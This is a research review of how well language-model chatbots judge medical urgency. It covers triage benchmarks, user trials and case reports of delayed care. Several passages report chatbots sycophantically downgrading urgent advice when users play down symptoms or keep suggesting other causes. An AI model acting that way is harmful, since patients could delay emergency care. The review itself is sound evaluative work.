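*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) uses 500 cases built from online consultations, mock doctor's visits and patients' messages. Each case has up to three stages. For instance, a patient might first report only dizziness and later add that one side of the body feels weak. At each stage, a model received one message containing everything the patient had disclosed so far and wrote a reply. The right reply was either to ask for missing information, advise self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. Urgent care covers both same-day care and the emergency department, so the earlier dispute over "be seen today" doesn't arise.

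The team tested 11 models on 269 stages. In one run the models got only the patient's words. In the other they also got a short prompt telling them to be brief and safe, give the right next action, and ask questions only when they needed more information to choose it. These are the error rates for four of the models and the average of all 11:

| Model | Over-triage, no prompt | Over-triage, prompt | Under-triage, no prompt | Under-triage, prompt |
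|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 17.5% | 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.7% | 33.1% | 17.5% | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.4% | 21.2% | 5.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 7.1% | 11.2% | 56.5% | 42.8% |
| Average of all 11 | 32.8% | 29.8% | 21.3% | 12.4% |

With the prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 under-triaged far less and over-triaged slightly more, while Claude Haiku 4.5 under-triaged more and over-triaged less. Among urgent cases alone, the average share that got a less urgent reply fell only from 27% to 24%.

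Even the drop in average under-triage may be partly an artefact of the limit on reply length. Hua and colleagues limited replies to 300 tokens, about 225 words, which cut some off before they reached a recommendation. About two-thirds of the under-triaged replies in the run without the prompt look incomplete, compared with a third in the run with it. If all the incomplete replies would have ended with the right advice, the prompt didn't reduce under-triage at all.

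### When the patient leaves something out

At 74 of the 269 stages, the patient had not yet given enough information to choose a level of care, so the models should have asked a question. They did so without recommending care first only 19.0% of the time, or 33.5% with the prompt, which explicitly allowed questions. The most common mistake in both runs was recommending a non-urgent appointment.

Asking for information is the lowest step on this scale, so any other reply at these 74 stages counts as over-triage. Such replies make up about two-thirds of over-triage without the prompt and about 60% with it. Much of the apparent excess caution is therefore advice given too early.

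The scoring was strict, though, because a reply that asked good questions but also recommended an appointment counted as a recommendation. When Hua and colleagues typed "I feel dizzy. What should I do?" into ChatGPT, it told the user to lie down, listed the symptoms that would justify calling 911, and asked its questions at the end. Many doctors might find that acceptable, but Hua and colleagues object that someone who is actually dizzy would struggle to pick out the next step.

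The models did better once they had all the information in a case. In the half of the test set that the team made public, average accuracy with the prompt was 58.4% over all stages and 73.9% at the final stage of each case. A test that uses only complete cases, like the Mount Sinai study, misses the errors models make at earlier stages. One weakness of the benchmark is that GPT-5.5, one of the models tested, helped write the cases and classified every reply. Two human reviewers checked a sample of 120 classifications, and one agreed with 95% of them and the other with 85%.

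### What happens when models can ask

A model in that test could ask a question but never got an answer. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) tests models in back-and-forth exchanges, although at a hospital triage desk rather than in a patient's home. Its 4,041 cases were built from emergency-department records. The model under test plays the nurse and starts with the patient's age, vital signs and some known conditions. Another model plays the patient and has the complaint, level of pain, medical history and medications. The nurse model can ask up to ten questions, and a checking step ties each fact the patient discloses to the original record.

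The models obtained facts at almost the same rate for the first six rounds, by which point each had about 53% of those available. By the tenth round, they ranged from 58% to 68%. GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weight model, obtained the most, ahead of GPT-5.6 (66%) and Claude Fable 5 (64%).

Zhu and colleagues then tested judgement separately by giving every model the same completed conversations and having it choose a level on the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which many American emergency departments use. The scale runs from level 1, for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, to level 5, for those who need little beyond an examination. GLM-4.7-Flash, the best at obtaining facts, had the worst under-triage rate, at 62.1%, so a model that gathers information well won't necessarily judge urgency well. GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37.3% of cases and Claude Fable 5 41.3%.

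The reference answer was the triage level in the hospital record. That level can be wrong, so some of the model answers counted as errors may be correct. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which 32.2% of the recorded levels met the study's definition of mistriage.

### Do models know when they are badly wrong?

Higher ESI numbers mean less urgency. With y for the recorded level and ŷ for the model's choice, Zhu and colleagues call under-triage severe when

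y is 1 or 2, and ŷ is 4 or 5.

Moving a patient from level 2 to level 4 is severe under this rule, but moving one from level 1 to level 3 isn't, although both are two steps.

Each model gave a probability for each of the five levels, and the researchers took the highest as its stated confidence. Most models with at least ten severe errors were about as confident in those errors as in their correct answers, or more confident. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were the exceptions, with lower average confidence on severe errors.

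This is somewhat more encouraging than the ChatGPT Health result, where stated confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers. A hospital could have staff review the cases where the model's confidence is lowest. But a difference in average confidence doesn't show how many severe errors staff would catch this way, or how many correct answers they would also have to check. Counting severe errors can also make a model look better than it is if it avoids the bottom of the scale. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model, made no severe errors because it never chose level 4 or 5, but it had the lowest score for matching the recorded levels.

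### Settling on the first complaint

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines why a model would do badly with a conversation that contains the evidence it needs. The team tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 425 simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. Each model chose an ESI level after the first four utterances, which contain the main complaint, and again after each further quarter of the conversation. The team measured agreement with the recorded level using weighted kappa, which penalizes larger errors more.

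The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 when given the complete written record, and between 0.32 and 0.47 when given only the first four utterances of the conversation. They scored between 0.33 and 0.46 when given the whole conversation, which included vital signs, history and other symptoms. The extra evidence did not help, and two of the models scored measurably worse with it.

The researchers then altered the conversations to find out which parts mattered. Deleting the opening lowered agreement at the first checkpoint by 0.02 to 0.21. Deleting later stretches changed almost nothing. When they moved the opening to the end, agreement returned to roughly its normal level once the models reached that part.

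The models could still find the later warning signs, but failed to judge urgency correctly from them. Given only the text after the opening, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified an average of 3.8 warning signs in common per conversation in the most urgent cases, compared with 1.8 in the least urgent. For the four open-weight models, the researchers could measure the probability p that the model gave to the right urgency level. Average surprisal (−ln p) rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 over the conversation, which means that the typical probability of the right answer fell to between a half and a sixth of its starting value.

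In a last experiment on 50 conversations, the models could wait before committing to a level, but most committed a quarter or half of the way through. Three emergency clinicians given the same conversations tended to wait longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. Three clinicians are a small comparison group, and they were also co-authors, but the gap is very large.

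The evidence that models ignore later turns is stronger than the evidence that they rely too much on the opening. Removing the opening lowered agreement at the end of the conversation by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the drop could be due to chance. The models had probably worked out the complaint from the rest of the conversation. They scored higher on 50 conversations written by clinicians, but again showed no clear gain between the first checkpoint and the last. Extended reasoning was off in the main runs, and turning it on didn't fix the problem.

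However, a user's later messages can change a model's advice for bad reasons. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three health chatbots that operate on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya, with a language model simulating the users. The chatbots recognised emergencies at first, then gave less urgent advice when the user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. When a pregnant user put her vaginal bleeding down to recent intercourse, one chatbot accepted that it was "not a problem". Another agreed that a child with an ear infection could wait until morning, although the child had just developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light. This happened with general-purpose models and with MedGemma. The team instructed the simulated users to push back, so we can't infer how often real patients would get the same response.

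### The best overall score can miss more urgent cases

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries*, had six models sort 300 messages to an online medical service into four levels: self-care, a scheduled visit, review by a clinician within 24 to 48 hours, and emergency care. Their main measure was macro-F1. For each level, precision P is the share of the model's choices that are right, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds. Then

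F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro-F1 is the average over the four levels. Over-triage lowers this score as well as under-triage, so a cautious model can rank badly.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score (macro-F1), at 0.475, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.404. But of the 63 messages that needed emergency care or a clinician within 48 hours, GPT-4o-mini put 62 in one of those two levels and Claude Haiku 4.5 put 55. GPT-4o-mini also had the lowest under-triage rate, at 5.3% of all messages. A service concerned mainly with missed urgent cases might reasonably choose GPT-4o-mini despite its lower overall score.

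Even this result depends on the cutoff used. Of the 26 true emergencies, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled 17 as emergencies and GPT-4o-mini 16. These are small numbers, and the reference answers came from two researchers rather than clinicians.

Zhou and Li also checked whether agreement between two models could replace human review. It worked fairly well for self-care, but when two models agreed that a message needed review within 48 hours, they were right only about a quarter of the time. Srirag and colleagues found that their six models agreed with each other more than with the recorded levels, so a vote among models would probably repeat their shared mistakes.

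### Repeatable and still wrong

A developer can make a model's answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses each word. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested how this affects safety, using GPT-4o-mini and symptom descriptions in Japanese. The model had to choose one of ten actions, from resting to calling an ambulance.

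In cases with red flags (symptoms that suggest an emergency), lowering the model's temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of runs that gave the most common answer from about 45% to about 92%. The model under-triaged 99.7% to 100% of these cases at both settings. At temperature 0, it most often recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache, a swollen face with throat discomfort, and bleeding that was hard to stop. The model often added that the person should act immediately, but this does little to help someone who has been told to rest at home.

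GPT-4o-mini is also the model that caught 62 of the 63 urgent messages in Zhou and Li's test. The prompts probably explain much of the difference. Zhou and Li gave the model definitions of each level and 12 worked examples. Harada told it to behave as a layperson rather than a clinician, so it may have been imitating an ordinary person's choices. The near-total failure rate also comes from only six red-flag scenarios, so it shouldn't be taken as an estimate for chatbots in general. Whatever the exact rate, getting the same answer every time doesn't show that the answer is right.

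### Which findings hold across settings

| Study | Who uses the answer | How the model gets the case | Direction of error | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | Patients | One message per stage, no answers to questions | Mostly over-triage | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Hospital staff | Interactive for questioning, completed conversation for scoring | Under-triage in 34–62% of cases | GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 |
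| Srirag and colleagues | Hospital staff | Growing transcript, model asks nothing | Towards the middle of the scale | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Zhou and Li | Staff sorting patients' messages | Single message | Mostly over-triage | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Harada | Patients | Single message | Under-triage of red flags | GPT-4o-mini |

The tendency to choose middle urgency levels, which Ramaswamy and colleagues suspected in ChatGPT Health, also appears in larger tests. All six models in Srirag's test under-triaged the most urgent patients at every checkpoint, and their answers were concentrated in levels 2 and 3. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy*, Heerschap, Foote and colleagues (2026) ran a patient-facing triage tool on 10,030 emergency records. It over-triaged 29.5% of them and under-triaged 13.1%, but it under-triaged 67.1% of the level 1 patients.

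That last figure matters much less for someone at home than it appears to. Nearly all of those errors put a level 1 patient at level 2. In a hospital this could delay life-saving treatment, but a patient at either level who is still at home needs emergency care immediately. Under-triage rates from hospital scales therefore don't measure the share of chatbot users who would wrongly stay home.

The balance between under-triage and over-triage depends heavily on the setting. Tests of the Mount Sinai cases found that answer format can change it, and wording can too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) reports that most models matched physicians on a set of baseline cases, but that superficial changes to how the patient presented shifted both harmful advice and needless escalation, by different amounts in different models. The effect of adding rules also varies. Rules raised under-triage to 29.8% in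 the tool that Heerschap and colleagues tested, whereas Janiszewski and colleagues cut over-triage from as much as 50% to at most 2% by having models follow nurses' telephone guidelines.

Newer models are not reliably safer on this evidence. Claude Fable 5 matched the recorded triage levels best in Zhu's test, but Qwen3.5-9B, a much weaker model overall, under-triaged fewer patients (33.7% against 41.3%). GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer large errors than several of the open-weight models and were less confident when they made severe ones. There appear to be no comparable triage results yet for models released since September 2026.

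## Why do people with a capable chatbot still choose the wrong level of care?

Most of the tests described so far scored what a model wrote, but a patient still has to read the advice and decide what to do. In a randomised trial at Oxford, people who used a chatbot chose the right level of care no more often than people who looked things up in their usual way. The users' answers left out much of what the chatbots could work out. The chatbots were also far worse at judging urgency than at naming illnesses, so even users who followed their advice exactly would often have chosen the wrong level of care.

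### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten medical scenarios as though they were happening at home. The scenarios ranged from a cold and hay fever to a clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. Each included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to pick out what mattered.

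Participants then chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, the emergency department or an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had unanimously agreed on the right level of care for each scenario. Four other doctors, who didn't know those answers, had listed the conditions a sensible person might consider.

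The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used one model, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without being told which. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, and most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the NHS one. Each group produced 600 answers. The team also gave every scenario directly to each model 60 times, to test the models without a participant involved.

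| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right disposition | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| User picks the right disposition | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

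Across all four groups, participants chose the right level of care 43.0% of the time, and no chatbot group differed significantly from the control group. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, so if about a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

With 600 answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups is about six percentage points either way. The "no better" result is therefore compatible with a small benefit or a small harm, but not with a benefit large enough to bring users up to GPT-4o's own score.

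People in every group tended to underestimate urgency. To compare the groups, Bean and colleagues used an effect size from the Mann–Whitney test:

f = U / (n₁ × n₂)

If one GPT-4o user and one member of the control group are picked at random, the probability that the GPT-4o user chose more urgent care is 0.536, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 would mean no difference. The p-value is 0.023, but the usual correction for testing three chatbots requires one below about 0.017. The trial therefore gives little evidence that chatbots frighten people into going to hospital, or that they correct people's tendency to wait.

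Bean and colleagues found that the control group was better than chatbot users at naming conditions, but they found no difference in deciding where to go for care, which matters more for safety. Their trial also had no separate group that relied on judgement alone. The results therefore only partly support the conclusion on their project page that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

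### Where the information drops out

On average, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with users. Fewer than 35% of the users' final answers included one. So about 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the chatbot made its suggestions, and at least 34 occurred after it had suggested a relevant condition.

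The 95% figure probably overstates the models' ability somewhat, because an answer counted as correct if it included any one condition on the doctors' list. A model that gives a long list is more likely to include a match than users, who listed only 1.33 conditions on average.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. In seven of these, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the chatbot asked. One participant with the gallstones scenario reported severe stomach pains but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

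The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes incomplete first messages as user error that caused about half of the mistakes. The count doesn't support that claim, because it covers first messages in a random sample of 30 conversations, whether or not they ended in a mistake. With so small a sample, the true share of incomplete first messages could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

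"User error" is an odd name for giving a chatbot incomplete information. *MTDiag* (2026), a set of diagnostic dialogues for testing models, points out that patients routinely misunderstand, misremember and poorly express their own history, which is why doctors draw it out through conversation. The Oxford participants had the facts written down in front of them, which made their job easier than a real patient's in that respect. They still left out important facts, presumably because they didn't know which ones were important.

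The chatbots also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. In two others, a model focused on a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot gave a participant in Britain part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

Even good suggestions often went unused. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so users did barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. This is unsurprising because choosing between possible causes is the hardest part of the task, and users, who had the least medical knowledge, had to do it themselves. One participant relied on the chatbot's tone,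 explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the chatbot's answers could be. Some users corrected a chatbot. One with the kidney-stone scenario noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it to the correct conclusion.

### Two accounts of the same headache

In the best-known example from the trial, two participants with the scenario about bleeding around the brain used GPT-4o. Each described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and discomfort in bright light. One received the reply that it might be a migraine or tension headache, with a recommendation for a dark, quiet room, fluids and painkillers. The other got advice to go to the emergency room or call emergency services, because the symptoms could mean meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

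Their messages were similar, but Bean and colleagues note beside the transcripts that only the participant who got the right advice mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. That participant also called it "the worst headache ever" and asked what action to take. A sudden, extremely severe headache is the classic sign of this kind of bleeding, so GPT-4o reasonably treated that message as more alarming.

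It wasn't reasonable to reassure the other participant. A severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light is a standard warning of meningitis, however it began. GPT-4o could also have asked how quickly the pain had started, and it didn't. (Two single replies can't tell us how much of the difference came from the wording, though, because a model can answer the same message differently on different occasions.)

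Andrew Bean, the paper's lead author, told the New York Times that "very, very small words make very big differences", and argued that chatbots should ask follow-up questions rather than leave users to write the perfect prompt. Flashman (2026), in *The weakest link in AI health advice is the patient–AI model conversation*, puts more emphasis on teaching the public how to use these tools. It would probably help to teach people general habits, such as saying when a symptom started and how bad it is. But teaching can't cover every symptom that might matter, and someone who already knew to mention the sudden onset would need the chatbot less.

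### Why exams and simulated patients failed to predict this

Developers often test medical models on exam questions before release. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a set of medical licensing exam questions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the model's exam score was higher than its users' accuracy in choosing the right level of care, and the two were largely uncorrelated. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users chose correctly.

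Exam questions give a model the facts, mostly relevant ones, and a specific question to answer. They test whether it can diagnose from a complete description, which these models could already do almost every time, but not whether it can get that description from a person or whether the person will understand and use the reply.

Simulated patients are much cheaper than real participants, but they did not reproduce how real people performed. The team had GPT-4o play a patient with no medical knowledge, consult each of the three models and answer the same two questions, for a total of 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the rates for real people. Their answers also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose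 the right level of care or none did.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated patients were also hard for people. When simulated accuracy in choosing the level of care was one point higher, human accuracy was only 0.20 to 0.33 points higher, depending on the model. For accuracy in identifying conditions, there was no relationship. These slopes are rough estimates from ten scenarios per model, but they give little reason to trust the simulation. A single model playing every patient probably describes each case well and in much the same way each time, whereas people differ in what they notice and how they put it.

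This is a problem for much of the evidence on newer models. Zhu et al. and Mittal et al. both used language models to play the patients or users, so conversations with real people could well go worse.

### How much of the problem is the conversation?

The fall from 95% to under 35% is in accuracy at naming conditions. For level of care, the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time. If all users had given the chatbot every fact and followed its advice, accuracy would have risen by about 13 points, and more than four in ten users would still have chosen the wrong service. The gap between the models' accuracy and their users' also depends on the model. GPT-4o alone was at least 20 points more accurate than its users, while Llama 3's lead over its users wasn't statistically significant.

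Danielle Bitterman, who studies patients' use of AI at Mass General Brigham, suggested to the New York Times that models are trained mainly on textbooks and case reports, and much less on the open-ended decision-making that doctors learn on the job. That would explain how a model can recognise an illness but misjudge how soon someone needs to be seen. The scoring may also have contributed, because only an exact match counted. Choosing the emergency department for a patient who needed an ambulance scored the same as choosing to stay home.

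Ethan Goh of Stanford objects that people may ask about an invented case differently from how they would ask about their own health. This difference could change the results in either direction. Someone in pain can say where it hurts without rereading a page of text, and has a stronger reason to keep asking. But they may also be frightened, confused or keen to hear that nothing is wrong, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that their trial leaves out such feelings.

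A more serious limitation is that all three models are now several generations old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. The team also used the models through developer interfaces rather than the companies' own apps. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a comparison of OpenAI's products, explains that the instructions, tools and safeguards around a model may differ between ChatGPT, ChatGPT Health and the developer interface, and that these differences can change the answer to the same question. The trial therefore did not quite test even the 2024 version of ChatGPT.

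### A trial in which nobody had to type

A trial in Germany removed one source of error by giving the chatbot all the facts. In March 2024, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, gave each of 600 people one of 27 cases that real patients had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care. They then read a ready-made answer, either from ChatGPT or from Ada, a symptom checker that had done well in earlier tests, and chose again. These were the shares who chose correctly:

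| Right level of care | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Before Ada | After Ada |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68.2% | 90.9% | 63.6% | 81.8% |
| See a doctor | 83.8% | 85.7% | 82.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-care | 16.3% | 8.1% | 13.1% | 36.9% |
| All cases | 54.8% | 54.2% | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Although ChatGPT had the full text of every case, people who read its answers did no better overall. They became less willing to treat minor problems at home, but they may have become better at recognising emergencies. The improvement for emergencies wasn't statistically significant with either tool, because few of the answers concerned one. Most people didn't change their minds, but of the 50 in the ChatGPT group who did, 39 moved to more urgent care.

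This looks like the opposite of the Oxford trial, where people tended to choose care that was not urgent enough. The two trials used different cases and scales, and the German participants were already sending most of the self-care cases to a doctor before they saw any advice. Whether users underestimate or overestimate urgency seems to depend heavily on the condition, as it does for the models.

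Three members of the research team had each entered the symptoms into Ada, and participants saw the majority result. A patient answering Ada's questions alone might have entered something different, so Ada's better result doesn't show that patients should switch to symptom checkers.

The same researchers interviewed 24 people while they used the tools, and the interviews help explain why advice has such an uneven effect. People compared the answer with what they already believed and readily accepted it if it fitted. If it didn't, some decided to see a doctor quickly to settle the matter. One participant had been "pretty sure" that the problem wasn't urgent, then became confused because ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. Others dismissed answers that sounded generic and trusted ones that mentioned details they had typed. A correct warning in generic wording may therefore influence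 people less than a wrong answer that sounds personal.

### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

A spokesperson for OpenAI told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are significantly better at health questions than GPT-4o and roughly six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More questions would help, but this comparison doesn't show how often the models now ask them. A sixfold increase could mean a rise from 1% to 6% of conversations or from 10% to 60%. In Hua and colleagues' test, even 2026 models usually gave a recommendation before asking for essential missing information.

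There is little evidence from people using newer models. The largest relevant trial finished in July 2025 in China, and its registry entry, reproduced by Syfrah (2025), gives the design but no results. The plan was for 6,360 adults to read one of 48 vignettes, choose between four levels of care, look the problem up with either DeepSeek or a search engine, and choose again. That would be a far more precise test than Oxford's. The researchers excluded DeepSeek users who took less than six minutes, but search-engine users only if they took less than three. This makes sense if chatting takes longer, but it may also have left a more diligent group of DeepSeek users, which could favour the chatbot.

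Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that none of the conversations met the study's preset criteria for a safety stop, although the physicians watching them corrected or supplemented up to six. The chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*. These results are encouraging about the chatbot's ability to take a history, but the study had no comparison group, and the patients already had an appointment within five days, so they did not have to decide whether to seek care.

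There is also some evidence about what patients do after using a tool built for assessing symptoms. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Cotte and colleagues, who looked at both intended and actual care and found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of services. Ada's result in the German trial is consistent with this, but neither finding shows how people would fare with a general-purpose chatbot.

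Simulations suggest that models are still much less accurate when they have to diagnose through conversation. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations and tested fifteen models on both versions. The models' diagnostic accuracy fell sharply in the consultations and stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, even though they kept asking relevant questions. Resident physicians scored nearly twice as high in the same simulations and needed fewer turns. The models often stopped too early, hedged instead of giving an answer, or missed findings that would have distinguished between diagnoses. Their accuracy also varied with the simulated patient's education and fluency.

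Newer models may well have narrowed the gap for real users, but nobody has yet shown this with the kind of evidence the Oxford study provided for the gap itself. More simulations won't settle the question, because simulated patients predicted human results so badly in that study.

### Do people trust the advice too much?

Laypeople seem to have trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kind of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences and rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy, completeness and appropriate urgency. The laypeople rated all three models about the same. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when the physicians considered them more accurate and complete. Ten laypeople with an average age of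 about 25 are a very small sample, but if this pattern held up, the best answers would be the hardest for patients to use.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) similarly concludes that people consider AI answers as valid as doctors' answers, even when the AI answers have low accuracy. The researchers also asked whether participants would follow the advice, but told them to imagine they were asking their own doctor, which probably made them more willing to say yes. The question also measured what people said they would do rather than what they did.

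*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* cites evidence that patients act on chatbot advice regardless of its quality. Participants in the two trials followed the advice less readily. In Germany, 83% of people who read ChatGPT's answer kept their original choice. In Oxford, many users left out relevant conditions that the chatbot had suggested. People making a decision usually already have an opinion to weigh the answer against, unlike people who rate an answer on its own.

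Bad advice still changes some people's minds. In the German trial, 36 people had chosen correctly before ChatGPT gave them wrong advice, and 14 of them abandoned the right choice. Kopka and colleagues also report how often people who started out wrong took up correct advice, but those figures are inconsistent. They count 170 people who started out wrong and then got correct advice from Ada, in a group where only about 141 people started out wrong. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether people are better at accepting good advice than at resisting bad advice.

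People's trust in a chatbot doesn't seem to depend much on whether it helped them. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care and were worse at naming conditions. Yet afterwards they were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### What happens in longer conversations

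Longer conversations should help if incomplete messages are the problem, but they also give the user more chances to talk the model out of a correct answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) measured it on medical questions and found it in 6.99% of responses in multi-turn conversations, compared with 2.53% of responses to single messages. The worst model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-70B, was sycophantic in 14.12% of its multi-turn responses.

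A user can have this effect without arguing. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) found that repeatedly raising other possible explanations makes a model less likely to stick to its original answer. The model also becomes worse at recognising the correct explanation when the user suggests it, and can confirm a mistaken self-diagnosis. It is normal for an anxious patient to keep asking "but could it be this instead?", but the answer may become less reliable each time.

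In triage, a shift towards less urgent advice is more dangerous than a shift towards more urgent advice. Mittal and colleagues' WhatsApp chatbots became less urgent in their advice when users pressured them, whereas a single comment from a relative didn't explain the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed. The Florida lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT's advice was also not urgent enough.

*MedKGEval* (2025) found that diagnosis and history-taking tended to get worse in longer Chinese-language dialogues, although large general-purpose models declined less. But it grouped conversations by length, and difficult cases probably take longer to discuss, so the wrong answers may be due to harder cases rather than the extra turns.

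An average sycophancy rate of 7% is also small compared with the losses in the Oxford trial, where about a quarter of the relevant conditions were lost before the chatbot could suggest them. A few good questions would probably help most patients more than the extra turns would harm them. The harm isn't inevitable either, since GPT-OSS-120B's sycophancy rate in *Why LLMs Give In* stayed below 1% in both short and long conversations.

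## How much delayed care and how many unnecessary visits result?

Nobody has counted how many people get emergency care late, or go to hospital needlessly, because of a chatbot's advice. Doctors have published individual cases of both, and surveys show that people act on the advice fairly often. The best data on what patients did after getting advice come from a purpose-built symptom app, not a general chatbot.

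### From wrong advice to harm

Wrong advice from a chatbot harms a patient only if the patient follows it, their care changes as a result, and the change makes the outcome worse. Researchers have measured in detail how often chatbots give wrong advice. The Oxford and German trials came close to measuring how often patients follow it, but their participants were making decisions about someone else's symptoms. Evidence on whether the advice changes care and worsens outcomes comes mainly from surveys and case reports.

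*Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the field, concludes that research on whether people follow chatbot advice mostly measures what they intend to do. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a test in which expert and non-expert raters both accepted only 31% of ChatGPT's 94 answers. It notes that the test measured misleading output, not how often anyone got a wrong diagnosis or late treatment.

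The harm from a delay depends on the illness. In testicular torsion, a twisted cord cuts off the blood supply to a testicle. *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion* (Alami, Soboh and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that surgery saves the testicle in over 90% of cases within six hours, about half after 12 hours and under 10% after 24. A patient with torsion who followed advice to see a doctor "within 24 to 48 hours", the most common kind of under-triage in the Mount Sinai test, would usually lose the testicle. Other delays do less damage. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* reports that doctors at a Japanese hospital diagnosed 49 of 408 strokes late, and that 18 patients missed an effective treatment as a result.

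### Published cases of delayed care

In the best-documented case, a 63-year-old man in Switzerland had a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief loss of blood flow to part of the brain that is often a warning sign of a stroke. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes how he began to have spells of double vision after a catheter procedure for an irregular heartbeat. The doctor who had done the procedure called them harmless after-effects but told him to see a GP or go to the emergency department if they came back.

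They did come back, and he asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, whether visual disturbance was possible after the procedure. ChatGPT replied that it was, advised him to tell his doctor, and said the disturbance would soon pass in most cases. He stayed home. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance. Scans showed no stroke, his remaining symptoms cleared up within an hour of his arrival on the stroke unit, and he went home two days later with no lasting damage.

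The phrase "caused by ChatGPT" is too strong. The man already suspected a stroke and hoped the chatbot would give him a milder explanation and save him the trip. A doctor had already reassured him, although the doctor's instruction for a second episode was safer than ChatGPT's advice. ChatGPT answered the man's question without finding out why he was asking. When Saenger and colleagues asked it directly whether the symptoms could be a stroke, it told them not to delay seeking care.

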